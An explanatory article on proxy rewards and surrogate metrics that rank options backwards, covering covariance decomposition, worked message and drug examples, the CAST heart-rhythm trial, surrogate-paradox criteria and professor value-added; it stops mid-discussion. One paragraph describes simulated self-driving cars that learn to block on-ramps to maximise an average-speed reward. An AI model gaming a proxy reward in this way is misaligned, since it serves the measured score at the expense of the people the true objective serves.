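# Proxy rewards that rank options backwards, and how to check the sign of a proxy before optimising it

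## What a proxy reward is, and how it can rank options backwards

A proxy reward, or proxy, is a measurement that people or programs try to raise in place of the outcome they want, called the true objective, because that outcome takes too long to observe. For example, a shop that messages its customers may want purchases over the following month but train its messaging software on clicks, which it can count the same day. Technology companies usually call the true objective the north star, and medical researchers call the proxy a surrogate.

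The message that gets a shop the most clicks can also get it the fewest purchases. Software that maximises clicks will then settle on the worst message for sales. This can happen even when the data contains no errors and clicks and purchases have a strong positive correlation among customers.

An arm is one of the options being compared, such as a message, a drug, a professor or a version of a language model. Under random assignment, chance alone decides which arm each person gets, so the groups start out alike on average and, apart from chance variation, any later difference between their averages comes from the arms. A policy is a rule for choosing arms, such as "always send message A" or "pick a message at random". Lift is the relative gain of one policy over another on a stated measure. If one policy converts 22% of users into buyers and another converts 20%, the first has a 10% lift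 in conversion. The measure needs to be named because the same policy can have a positive lift on the proxy and a negative lift on the true objective.

### Why the true objective comes too late

Retention and revenue per customer may take 30, 60 or 90 days to measure, but decisions are due sooner. In *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, Chen (2026) describes a retailer that enrols customers in an email experiment over four weeks and counts a purchase within two weeks of exposure as a conversion. At a review 2.8 weeks in, the purchase window has closed for only two sevenths of the customers enrolled so far. The retailer already has website visits and add-to-cart events for everyone, because these arrive within a day or two. It can wait until week six, when the last window closes, or decide now and use visits and add-to-cart events as a proxy for the missing purchases.

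Large platforms face this choice thousands of times a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. They usually monitor long-term business outcomes quarterly or yearly. Everyone at the workshop agreed that platforms could not feasibly run typical experiments long enough to observe those outcomes directly.

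Slow outcomes are an even bigger problem for a program that learns while it runs. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes a push-notification system on a large marketplace that uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from rewards which message to send to which user. The bandit needs feedback soon after each message, but conversions take 30 days to observe.

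Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, give a reason besides delay for using proxies. The north star often moves so little in a one- or two-week experiment that nobody can tell its movement from noise. They want a proxy to have both sensitivity, meaning that it shows a statistically detectable change when the product changes, and directionality, meaning that its change agrees with the long-term change in the north star. A proxy that ranks options backwards lacks directionality, though it may be very sensitive.

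### Correlation across people and correlation across arms

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. To compute it, we multiply how far each user's proxy value is above or below the proxy's average by how far their true objective value is above or below its own average, and average these products over all users. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations (the typical spread of each quantity) gives a correlation between −1 and +1.

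The unit-level correlation compares the proxy with the true objective across individual people or events, while the arm-level correlation compares their averages across arms, with one data point per arm. With only a handful of arms, analysts often use Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the arms on each measure, starting at 1 for the lowest, and correlates the ranks, so only the order of the values matters. It is +1 if both measures put the arms in the same order and −1 if one order is the exact reverse of the other.

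An identity known as the law of total covariance connects the two levels. Write r for the proxy, Y for the true objective, a for the arm and E for an average:

Cov(r, Y) = E[ Cov(r, Y | a) ] + Cov( E[r | a], E[Y | a] )

The left side is the covariance over all users. On the right, the within-arm term is the covariance among users who got the same arm, averaged over the arms, and the between-arm term is the covariance of the arm averages. The equation holds because each user's distance from the overall average is their distance from their own arm's average plus that arm's distance from the overall average. Multiplying out gives the two terms on the right plus cross products, which average to zero because users' distances from their own arm's average cancel out within each arm.

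The two terms in the identity need not have the same sign. The within-arm term depends on how people differ under the same treatment. As Sigerson and colleagues note, people who are more active on a platform this week are also more likely to stay, partly because of lasting traits such as how much free time they have. That produces a positive covariance in every arm, even though the messages don't change how much free time anyone has. The between-arm term depends on what the treatments do, and treatments usually differ much less than people do. So the within-arm term tends to be far larger and to determine the sign of the unit-level correlation.

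But choosing an arm by its proxy means comparing arm averages, so only the between-arm term matters for that choice. A program that personalises makes the same comparison separately for each kind of user.

### Three messages, worked through

Suppose a company sends users messages A, B and C at random in equal shares, and the messages convert 10%, 20% and 30% of their recipients. The proxy for each user is conversion (1 if the user converts, 0 if not) plus a fixed bonus for the curiosity the message provokes: 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. A real company would not yet know who will convert, so the formula stands in for a same-day signal that closely follows later conversion and also responds to curiosity.

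| Message | Conversion rate | Bonus | Average proxy | Covariance within the arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Within one arm, every user gets the same bonus, so the proxy varies only because conversion varies. The covariance within an arm is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), where p is the arm's conversion rate. The within-arm term is the average of the three values in the last column, 0.1533.

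The between-arm term uses each message's distance from the overall averages, which are 0.2 for conversion and 0.4 for the proxy. Message A is 0.1 below average on conversion and 0.1 above on the proxy, so the product is −0.01. Message B is average on both, so its product is 0. Message C is 0.1 above average on conversion and 0.1 below on the proxy, which again gives −0.01. The between-arm term is the average of the three products, about −0.0067.

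The total covariance is therefore about 0.147. Conversion and proxy each have a variance of 0.16, so the unit-level correlation is 0.147 / 0.16, or about +0.92. The arm-level correlation is −1 because the proxy reverses the order of the messages.

Someone who optimises this proxy sends A to everybody. The average proxy rises 25%, from 0.4 under random sending to 0.5, but conversion falls 50%, from 20% to 10%. That is 67% lower than the conversion rate from always sending C.

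The bonus causes all of this, and the within-arm term doesn't depend on the bonus at all. Here is what happens as the bonus grows:

| Bonus for A, B, C | Average proxy for A, B, C | Between-arm term | Unit-level correlation | Arm-level correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | +0.0067 | +1.00 | +1 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | +0.98 | undefined (a tie) |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | −0.0067 | +0.92 | −1 |
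| 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | −0.0200 | +0.72 | −1 |

If B's bonus is always half of A's, the ranking reverses once A's bonus exceeds 0.2, but the unit-level correlation stays positive until A's bonus reaches 4.8. Between those values, someone who checks only the unit-level correlation will approve a proxy that ranks the worst message highest.

A high unit-level correlation also doesn't show whether the proxy ranks the messages correctly. If the bonuses are reversed, so that A gets nothing, B gets 0.2 and C gets 0.4, the proxy ranks the messages correctly and its unit-level correlation is +0.94, close to the backwards version's +0.92. Lee and colleagues found the same thing in a similar simulation, with conversion rates evenly spaced from 10% to 30% and random noise in the proxy. Their backwards proxy had a unit-level rank correlation of +0.77 and an arm-level one of −1, while a matched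 proxy with its bonuses in the right order had +0.80 and +1.

The arm-level correlation is also only a summary. If a proxy puts nine of ten arms in the right order but gives its highest score to the worst arm, the rank correlation is still about +0.45, yet optimising the proxy selects the worst arm. With three arms in exactly reversed order, the rank correlation is −1 and optimising the proxy again selects the worst arm, so the sign of the correlation matches the result.

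### What the bonus breaks

The bonus violates a standard condition under which a proxy would be safe. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) states this condition, the surrogacy assumption, for the surrogate index, which is a prediction of the long-term outcome from short-term measurements, fitted on past data. The assumption is that once an analyst knows a user's index, also knowing the treatment gives no more information about the long-term outcome. A further assumption, comparability, is that short-term and long-term outcomes are related in the same way in the past data as in the new experiment.

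Surrogacy fails if the three-message proxy includes some noise. Among users with the same score, curiosity accounts for more of the score in those who got A than in those who got C, and fewer of the A users convert. Without noise, the score identifies the converters exactly, because every converter scores at least 1 and nobody else scores above 0.4. Chen adds that analysts can't check the surrogacy assumption directly when they never observe treatment and long-term outcome together.

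Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define hackable proxies in *Correlated Proxies*, a paper on reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward. They require a proxy reward to correlate positively with the true reward under some base policy, and they call the proxy hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. The three-message proxy is hackable by this definition. With random sending as the base policy, the correlation is +0.92, and the policy that maximises the proxy, "always send A", converts 10% of users, compared with 20% for random sending.

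In their traffic example, the proxy fails in a different way. A few self-driving cars share a simulated road with human drivers, and average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two go together under ordinary driving. But cars that maximise average speed learn to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramp never finish their commutes. Human drivers almost never do this, so the problem would barely show up in data from ordinary driving. In the three-message case, the company has already sent each message to a third of its users, so once the conversions mature, anyone who computes the arm averages can see the reversal.

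A proxy that ranks arms backwards is useless for choosing between them, but its unit-level correlation with the true reward can still help to measure them. *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (2026) describes a simulated search for the best of eight arms, with the proxy averages deliberately in the opposite order to the true averages. The search algorithm used the proxy to explain part of the noise in each individual reward, not to rank the arms. With a unit-level correlation of ρ, this can shrink the variance to 1 − ρ² times its original size. When the proxy explained a good part of the noise, the algorithm needed substantially fewer observations of the true reward, and its error rate stayed below 5%.

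This doesn't mean that backwards proxies are common. Most of the participants Sigerson and colleagues brought together thought that effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. The exceptions they named were changes to content-quality or relevance signals, aggressive monetisation in games, and some pricing experiments. They also suspected that published work overstates reversals because reversals are more interesting to write about, and they conceded that systematic public evidence is scarce. Much of the evidence they cite compares early and later readings of the same metric. Using clicks as a proxy for purchases is arguably a harder case, because the two are different metrics.

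### Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy

In Simpson's paradox, a relation that holds within every group changes sign when the groups are pooled. A comparison of kidney-stone treatments found that open surgery succeeded more often than closed procedures on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%), but less often overall (78% against 83%). Doctors had given open surgery mostly to patients with large stones, who were harder to treat.

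Proxy and conversion are positively correlated within each arm and across all users pooled, so the three messages don't produce a Simpson's paradox in this sense. Only the arm averages are negatively correlated, and the between-arm term would have to be 23 times as large to reverse the sign of the total.

The ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups, is closer. *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation* dates the famous demonstration to 1950 and the name to 1958. In that demonstration, the sociologist William Robinson used the 1930 US census to show that states with a larger share of immigrants had lower illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53 (later researchers corrected it to −0.46). Among individuals the correlation was +0.12, so immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate. The state-level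 correlation was negative because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native population was more literate.

Trusting a proxy because of its unit-level correlation is the same mistake in the opposite direction. *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research*, a methods guide, calls inferring a relation between groups from a relation between individuals the atomistic fallacy. Robinson's example is a reason to distrust group averages when the question is about individuals. But a company choosing between messages needs to know how average conversion would differ if everyone got A instead of C. This is a question about groups, so the arm averages are the right data.

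They are the right data only because the company sent the messages at random. If it had sent A mostly to newcomers, who rarely buy anything, A's low conversion rate might reflect the newcomers rather than the message, just as open surgery's overall success rate reflected the large stones.

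## Heart-rhythm drugs and the surrogate paradox

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers. These beats cause few or no symptoms, but patients who have them are more likely to die, and doctors in the 1980s often prescribed drugs to suppress them. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) describe both the risk and the practice in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. The number of extra beats, which a portable recorder can count, served as a proxy for survival.

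Nobody had shown that suppressing the beats kept patients alive. According to Wiki Journal Club, the trials of the 1970s and 1980s were too small to settle the question. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) reports that earlier records on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, covered more than 3,000 patients and showed no sign of serious harm. But some of these patients will die suddenly whatever they take, so a few extra deaths per hundred are hard to notice without a placebo group.

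### The trial and the deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began enrolling patients in June 1987. Its investigators planned to randomise 4,400 heart-attack survivors at 27 centres to placebo or one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine), according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Patients needed at least six extra beats an hour to qualify.

Before randomisation, doctors looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this titration phase. A drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and the investigators randomised only those patients, to the active drug or to placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already responded on the proxy, so if suppression saved lives, the benefit should have appeared in these patients.

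After an average of ten months, the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial. In *Preliminary report* (1989) they counted 56 deaths among 730 patients on the two drugs (7.7%) and 22 among 725 on placebo (3.0%). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The final count, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarised, included 43 more patients:

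| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Non-lethal problems, such as fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks, were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor who tracked these as well as extra beats would still have missed the harm.

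Moricizine had caused no such excess by then, and the trial continued with it as CAST-II. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), the investigators changed the protocol to enroll patients at higher risk, allow a higher dose, and add a placebo group to the titration phase. In the original trial, everyone took an active drug during titration, so the comparison with placebo left out any deaths in that phase.

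The new placebo group revealed moricizine's early harm. In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients without it. For the long-term phase, the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.40). The investigators stopped the trial early because of the deaths in the first two weeks and because a long-term benefit was very unlikely.

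### A definition in terms of causal effects

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named the surrogate paradox and defined it through average causal effects. The average causal effect of a treatment on an outcome, ACE for short, is the average outcome if everyone got the treatment minus the average outcome if nobody did. The ACE of a proxy on an outcome is the same kind of difference, for an imagined intervention that sets everyone's proxy to its good value instead of its bad one. With T for the treatment, r for the proxy, Y for the true objective, and higher values better for both r and Y, the paradox is:

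ACE(T → r) > 0 and ACE(r → Y) > 0, but ACE(T → Y) < 0

In other words, the treatment improves the proxy, improving the proxy improves the outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse.

CAST may not meet this definition. The trial measured the drugs' effect on survival, and titration showed that they suppressed extra beats. But nobody has measured how eliminating the extra beats, with nothing else changed, affects survival. Cardiologists knew only that patients with fewer extra beats lived longer. CAST does fit a looser definition that replaces the middle condition with a positive association between proxy and outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition.

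### Three routes to the paradox

VanderWeele (2013) described three ways a treatment can improve a proxy but harm the outcome. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* (MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher, 2015) presents them as questions to ask before trusting a proxy.

A treatment may improve the proxy but do harm in another way. Suppose a calm rhythm raises a patient's chance of surviving the year by 2 percentage points. A drug calms everyone's rhythm, but its toxicity lowers that chance by 5 points. Survival falls by 3 points even though every patient's rhythm, the proxy, has improved. Chemotherapy carries this risk when doctors judge it by whether the cancer has progressed after six months, because it can also damage the heart, kidneys and lungs.

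A proxy may be correlated with the outcome only because something else affects both. Suppose half the patients have strong hearts and half have weak ones. Without treatment, 90% of the strong-hearted patients and 10% of the weak-hearted have a calm rhythm, which slightly lowers survival, from 96% to 94% in the strong-hearted and from 80% to 78% in the weak-hearted. Patients with a calm rhythm still survive more often overall (92.4% against 81.6%), because most of them have strong hearts. A drug that calms everyone's rhythm and does nothing else lowers survival from 87% to 86%. This is a paradox only under the looser definition, since a calm rhythm doesn't help anyone here.

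Might the treatment move the proxy in different people from those in whom the proxy matters? Chen and colleagues built an example of this around antiarrhythmic drugs, with invented numbers that Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, reproduce. The drug affects survival only through the rhythm. There are two kinds of patient, whom doctors can't tell apart ("vulnerable" and "robust" are labels added here for readability):

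| Kind of patient | Share | Calm rhythm without drug | Calm rhythm with drug | Survival with extra beats | Survival with calm rhythm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable | 30% | 98% | 79% | 0% | 98% |
| Robust | 70% | 2% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

The drug calms the rhythm of nearly all the robust patients, who would almost all have survived anyway. It also disturbs the rhythm of about a fifth of the vulnerable patients, who die without a calm rhythm. Overall, the drug raises the share of patients with a calm rhythm by 62 percentage points. Survival would be 30 points higher if every patient had a calm rhythm than if none did, but the drug lowers survival by 4.9 points, from 97.4% to 92.5%.

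A short formula shows where the sign comes from. If the proxy has only two values and the treatment works only through it, the treatment changes each person's outcome by its effect on their proxy times the effect of the proxy on their outcome. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus a covariance, so

ACE(T → Y) = ACE(T → r) × ACE(r → Y) + Cov(effect of T on r, effect of r on Y)

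where the covariance runs across people. In the example, the product is 0.622 × 0.301 = +0.187 and the covariance is −0.236, which gives −0.049. Someone who knows both average effects and multiplies them gets the wrong sign, because the drug improves the proxy least where it counts most.

### Which routes fit CAST

Harm that bypasses the proxy is the explanation that best fits CAST. Most of the excess deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* attributes them to a proarrhythmic effect, in which a drug given to treat one rhythm disturbance causes a worse one. A count of extra beats doesn't measure that danger. The drugs also seem to have made new heart attacks deadlier. Eleven patients in the drug group died from shock after a new attack, compared with 3 in the placebo group. The investigators wrote in their final report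 that they didn't know the mechanism, so this explanation is an inference from the causes of death.

Confounding probably also played a part. Heart damage can plausibly cause both extra beats and sudden death, in which case suppressing the beats would do little to offset the drugs' harm. Echt and colleagues mention that extra beats predict death independently of how well the heart pumps, so weak pumping can't be the whole explanation, but other kinds of damage could be. However, confounding alone would make the drugs useless rather than deadly, unless having fewer extra beats is itself harmful. CAST can't rule this out, because no group in it had their extra beats suppressed by other means.

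The third route doesn't fit CAST well. In Chen and colleagues' example, the drug has to disturb the heart rhythm of the vulnerable patients, but the CAST investigators had screened out patients whose extra beats the drugs didn't suppress.

### Harm to individuals when the average improves

Averages can also hide harm. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) defines a version of the paradox based on the share of people a treatment harms. Let c₁ be the largest share of people whose proxy the treatment may worsen, and c₂ the largest share whose outcome a better proxy may worsen. The individual surrogate paradox occurs if the treatment worsens the outcome of more than c₁ + c₂ of all people. In the simplest case both limits are zero, so the treatment worsens nobody's proxy and a better proxy harms nobody, yet the treatment harms someone.

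Their medical example is warfarin, which helps patients with an irregular heartbeat survive by preventing strokes but can also cause fatal bleeding. In their numerical example, both limits are zero and the treatment raises the success rate by 3 percentage points on average, but it helps 26.5% of people and harms 23.5%.

No trial can directly count the people a treatment harms, because nobody gets both the treatment and the placebo, but death rates in the two groups set limits on the number. In CAST, 8.3% of the drug group and 3.5% of the placebo group died. Ignoring sampling error, at least 4.8% of the patients would therefore have died on the drugs and survived on placebo. The share can't exceed 8.3%, the total who died on the drugs. At the lower limit, the drugs would have saved no one, and at the upper limit they would have saved all of the 3.5% who would have died on placebo.

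Ma and colleagues prove that a treatment that works only through a two-valued proxy can't produce the individual paradox. The paradox can occur when the proxy has three or more values, because the limit c₂ applies separately to each pair of values. Moving from low to medium can harm some people and moving from medium to high can harm others, and the two groups together can exceed the limit.

### Prentice's criterion and strong correlations

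The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a proxy in 1989. He wanted a valid test of whether the treatment affects the proxy to also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His main working criterion is the surrogacy assumption applied to a single proxy, which requires that among patients with the same proxy value, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help predict the outcome.

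Prentice's criterion can hold whichever way the outcome moves with the proxy, and however the treatment changes the spread of proxy values. Suppose a proxy can be 0, 1 or 4, and the chance of a good outcome at those values is 20%, 80% and 90%, with or without treatment. The criterion holds exactly, and the correlation between proxy and outcome across all patients is positive. Without treatment, everyone has a proxy of 1. The treatment moves half the patients down to 0 and half up to 4. The average proxy doubles from 1 to 2, but the share of good outcomes falls from 80% to 55%.

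An analyst who used the three percentages to predict outcomes would get 55% and reject the treatment. The surrogate index works this way, which is why it is safe when surrogacy and comparability both hold. The mistake is to maximise the average of the raw proxy instead of the average predicted outcome.

Ma and colleagues give an example that fails for another reason. An unmeasured trait W raises the proxy and lowers the outcome:

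r = T + W + noise

Y = −2T + r − 4W + noise

The treatment raises the proxy by 1, and each unit of the proxy adds 1 to the outcome. But the treatment also directly lowers the outcome by 2, so its total effect is −1. Prentice's criterion still holds because, among people with the same proxy value, treated people have a W that is lower by half a unit on average, which adds 2 to their outcome and exactly cancels the direct harm. However, anyone who plots the outcome against the proxy will see the outcome fall by 1 for each unit of the proxy and will correctly expect harm. The example misleads only people who rely on the proxy's causal effect and ignore the plot.

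The criterion can also fail for a treatment that affects the outcome only through the proxy, if the proxy and the outcome have an unmeasured common cause (*On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, 2020). This happens in Chen and colleagues' example, where 97% of patients with extra beats survive without the drug and only 10% survive with it. Without the drug, 99% of patients with extra beats are robust. With it, most robust patients have a calm rhythm, so 90% of the patients who still have extra beats are vulnerable.

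A strong correlation between proxy and outcome doesn't make the proxy safer to optimise, as the three messages showed. Even a perfect correlation within each trial arm doesn't guarantee that a treatment that raises the proxy will improve the outcome. If untreated patients have an outcome equal to their proxy and treated patients have an outcome equal to their proxy minus 2, a treatment that raises everyone's proxy by 1 lowers everyone's outcome by 1.

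It is hard to show that a proxy meets Prentice's criterion, even when it does. MacCormick and colleagues point out that an analyst would have to prove that the treatment makes no difference to the outcome at a given proxy value, and a statistical test can reject that claim but can't prove it.

### Conditions that secure the sign

Three conditions together guarantee that a treatment which improves the proxy doesn't harm the average outcome. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, trace a similar set to Wang and Taylor (2002). Let f₁(r) be the average outcome of treated patients with proxy value r, and f₀(r) the same for the control group.

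1. The outcome improves, or at least doesn't get worse, as the proxy rises: f₀(r) never decreases.
2. The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the proxy upwards. For every threshold, at least as large a share of treated patients as of controls is above it. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance.
3. The remaining treatment effect at a given proxy value isn't harmful: f₁(r) ≥ f₀(r) for every r.

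To see why they are enough, write r₁ for the proxy values in the treated group and r₀ for those in the control group. The average outcomes of the two groups are E[f₁(r₁)] and E[f₀(r₀)]. Adding and subtracting E[f₀(r₁)] splits the treatment effect in two:

ACE(T → Y) = E[ f₁(r₁) − f₀(r₁) ] + ( E[ f₀(r₁) ] − E[ f₀(r₀) ] )

The third condition makes the first part at least zero. The second part is the change in outcome that the control group's curve gives for the shift in the proxy. It is at least zero because the treatment moves the proxy upwards and the curve never falls.

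None of this requires the proxy to cause the outcome. In a randomised trial, the formula holds even if unmeasured factors affect both the proxy and the outcome, provided the control group includes patients across the range of proxy values in the treated group.

Each failure above breaks at least one condition. The treatment that splits patients between 0 and 4 leaves more of them below 1, so it doesn't shift the whole distribution upwards. In Ma and colleagues' equations, the outcome falls as the proxy rises. Chen and colleagues' drug meets the first two conditions but fails the third among patients with extra beats, where the shift in the proxy contributes +0.6 percentage points and the remaining effect contributes −5.5. Survival fell in CAST, so the third condition must have failed there if the drugs reduced extra beats across the whole distribution and fewer extra beats went with better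 survival in the placebo group.

Analysts can test all three conditions in a randomised study that recorded both the proxy and the outcome. Hsiao and colleagues published tests for them in 2026, and their software, *SurrogateParadoxTest* on R-universe, runs the tests without assuming a particular shape for the curves. By contrast, VanderWeele's own conditions, which Ma and colleagues restate, must hold separately at every level of the common causes of proxy and outcome, so analysts cannot check them when some of those causes are unmeasured.

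An analyst who has the outcomes can compare the two groups directly and doesn't need the conditions to learn the sign. The conditions are useful for the next study, where only the proxy is available, but the analyst can then test only the upward shift of the proxy. The conditions are also stricter than necessary. A small harm at one proxy value violates the third condition even if the benefits elsewhere outweigh it, so a failed test doesn't prove that the proxy reverses.

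### Taking a proxy into a new study

Hsiao and colleagues give two recent examples of drugs approved on a proxy. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and two years later it turned out to reduce deaths from heart disease as well. The agency also approved aducanumab because it removed visible plaque from the brains of Alzheimer's patients, but by their account later results showed no effect on how patients fared. Neither drug improved its proxy while making patients worse, but nobody could have known that from the proxy alone.

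Yin and colleagues found a way to rule out a reversal without outcome data from the new trial, provided the proxy has two values and the treatment works only through it. Analysts calculate a threshold from an earlier control group and the new trial's proxy data, then use an outside estimate of the proxy's causal effect on the outcome to check that the effect is positive and exceeds the threshold. In Chen and colleagues' example, the threshold is 0.372 and the effect is 0.301, so the criterion correctly does not rule out a reversal. When the effect doesn't exceed the threshold, a reversal is consistent with the data but not certain.

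Resilience measures estimate how different the new study would have to be for the sign to flip. Hsiao and colleagues take the curves f₁ and f₀ from an earlier study and generate many altered versions within a chosen distance of the originals. They apply each altered pair to the proxy values in the new study and calculate the resulting treatment effect. They call the share of negative effects the resilience probability, although a high value means that the paradox is more likely. If slight changes to the curves produce many negative effects, the proxy isn't safe to use in the new study.

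The answer depends on how much the analyst allows the curves to change, and the proxy data from the new study can't show how much they actually change. Data from several earlier studies would at least show how much the curves differ in practice, and Hsiao and Parast extend the method to use multiple studies in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026).

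Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, address a different uncertainty. Since no patient gets both treatments, researchers can't observe how a person's result under one relates to their result under the other. Liu and colleagues look for the transformation of the proxy that best predicts individual treatment effects in the worst case among the relationships they consider plausible. If the data are consistent with the proxy and the outcome moving in opposite directions, the method shrinks the transformed proxy towards zero, in effect ignoring it. The method allows the mix of patients to change between studies but assumes that patients with the same measured characteristics respond in the same way. Hsiao and colleagues' method is for cases where the link between proxy and outcome itself may change.

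Nearly all of this work compares one treatment with one control. With two arms, the arm-level correlation can only be +1 or −1, unless the arms tie, so it shows only whether the proxy and the outcome favour the same arm. Medical statisticians get more data points by comparing treatment effects across many trials. A company or a university often has many arms in a single setting and wants to rank them. To guarantee the ranking of ten arms with the three conditions, an analyst would order them by proxy and check the conditions for each of the nine neighbouring pairs. If the outcomes have already been measured, it is much easier to compare the ten average outcomes directly.

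## Professors whose students did well at first and worse later

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Each professor of introductory calculus is therefore like an arm of a drug trial, but with more arms than the usual two or three. The proxy is how well a professor's students do in calculus, which the academy knows within a semester. The true objective is how well the same students do in the later courses that build on calculus.

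Schools and colleges already judge teaching by measures that are available quickly. Some school systems tie teachers' bonuses and dismissals to their pupils' test scores, and many US colleges use student evaluations to decide on promotion and tenure.

### Random assignment and common exams

At most colleges, a professor's results partly reflect who signed up for the class. De Vlieger, Jacob and Stange note that college students can largely choose which classes they take and when. Students at the academy can't choose their professors in required courses. The registrar spreads women evenly across a course's classes, called sections, then male recruited athletes, then everyone else, and places students at random within each group.

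Carrell and West checked whether academic ability was balanced across sections by comparing each section with 10,000 simulated sections of the same size. They ran 80 tests at the 5% level, so about four should have failed by chance. One failed under one statistical method and three under another.

All students take about 30 core courses, and nine of these, including physics, mechanics and aeronautics, require introductory calculus. Even future humanities majors have to take them, so if a bad calculus professor puts students off the subject, the damage can still show up in their later grades.

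Professors who teach the same course follow the same syllabus and give the same exams at the same time. In calculus they also share the marking, so one professor marks question 1 for every student and another marks question 2. They set no quizzes of their own. A lenient marker therefore can't do much to raise their own students' marks relative to other students'.

The data cover 10,534 students who attended between autumn 2000 and spring 2007, and 421 professors who taught 2,820 sections of calculus and the later courses. The published version, Carrell and West (2010), lists the rank and experience of 91 calculus professors.

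### Estimating a professor's effect

A professor's value added is the amount by which their students outperform similar students of an average professor. It is an arm-level measure, the average result for one arm after adjustment for differences in the students' backgrounds. Leaving out the terms for the professors who teach the later courses, the model is:

calculus score = background + semester + λ₁ + section shock + individual error

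later score = background + semester + λ₂ + section shock + individual error

Here λ₁ is the calculus professor's effect on calculus scores, and λ₂ is their effect on scores in later courses. A section shock is anything that affects a whole class, such as a disruptive student or, by chance, an unusually able group. Most professors teach several sections, so analysts can separate a professor's effect, which recurs in every section they teach, from a shock, which does not.

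Both effects are small but real. A professor one standard deviation better than average on λ₁ raises calculus scores by about 5% of the standard deviation among students, or about 0.6% of the final mark. The spread of λ₂ is almost the same. Carrell and West also checked whether later professors appeared to affect students' earlier calculus scores. If assignment is random, this effect has to be zero, and they found that it was.

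Section shocks could distort the comparison of λ₁ with λ₂. A class that happens to get able students does well in both calculus and the later courses, so its professor looks good on both measures. This error pushes the two sets of effects towards a positive correlation, so if it isn't corrected it could hide a reversal but couldn't produce one.

Carrell and West (2008), in a working paper also titled *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, removed the shared error by multiplying the calculus result of one section by the later result of a different section taught by the same professor. The first result is λ₁ + e and the second is λ₂ + e′. Because the two sections contain different students, assigned at random, e and e′ are unrelated, and the average product across professors is the covariance of λ₁ and λ₂. In 2010 they instead gave the section shocks their own terms in the model. Analysts of experiment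 archives have the same problem with shared error and use related methods.

### How strong the reversal is

Carrell and West estimated the covariance of λ₁ and λ₂ at −0.0004, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0051 to +0.0043. Dividing this estimate by the product of the two estimated standard deviations gives a correlation of about −0.15. With those standard deviations, a correlation of +1 or −1 would give a covariance of only ±0.0026, so every possible correlation is consistent with the interval.

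They also express the result as persistence, the share of a professor's calculus effect that carries over into later courses:

persistence = Cov(λ₁, λ₂) / Var(λ₁) = −0.0004 / 0.0028 = −0.14

A persistence of 1 would mean that the whole gain lasts, and 0 would mean that it fades away. A negative value would mean that professors who raise calculus scores reduce later scores. In 2008, Carrell and West used three different methods and got −0.18, −0.60 and −0.31, the last of which was statistically significant. In 2010, the method that gave −0.31 again produced a negative value, but it was not statistically significant.

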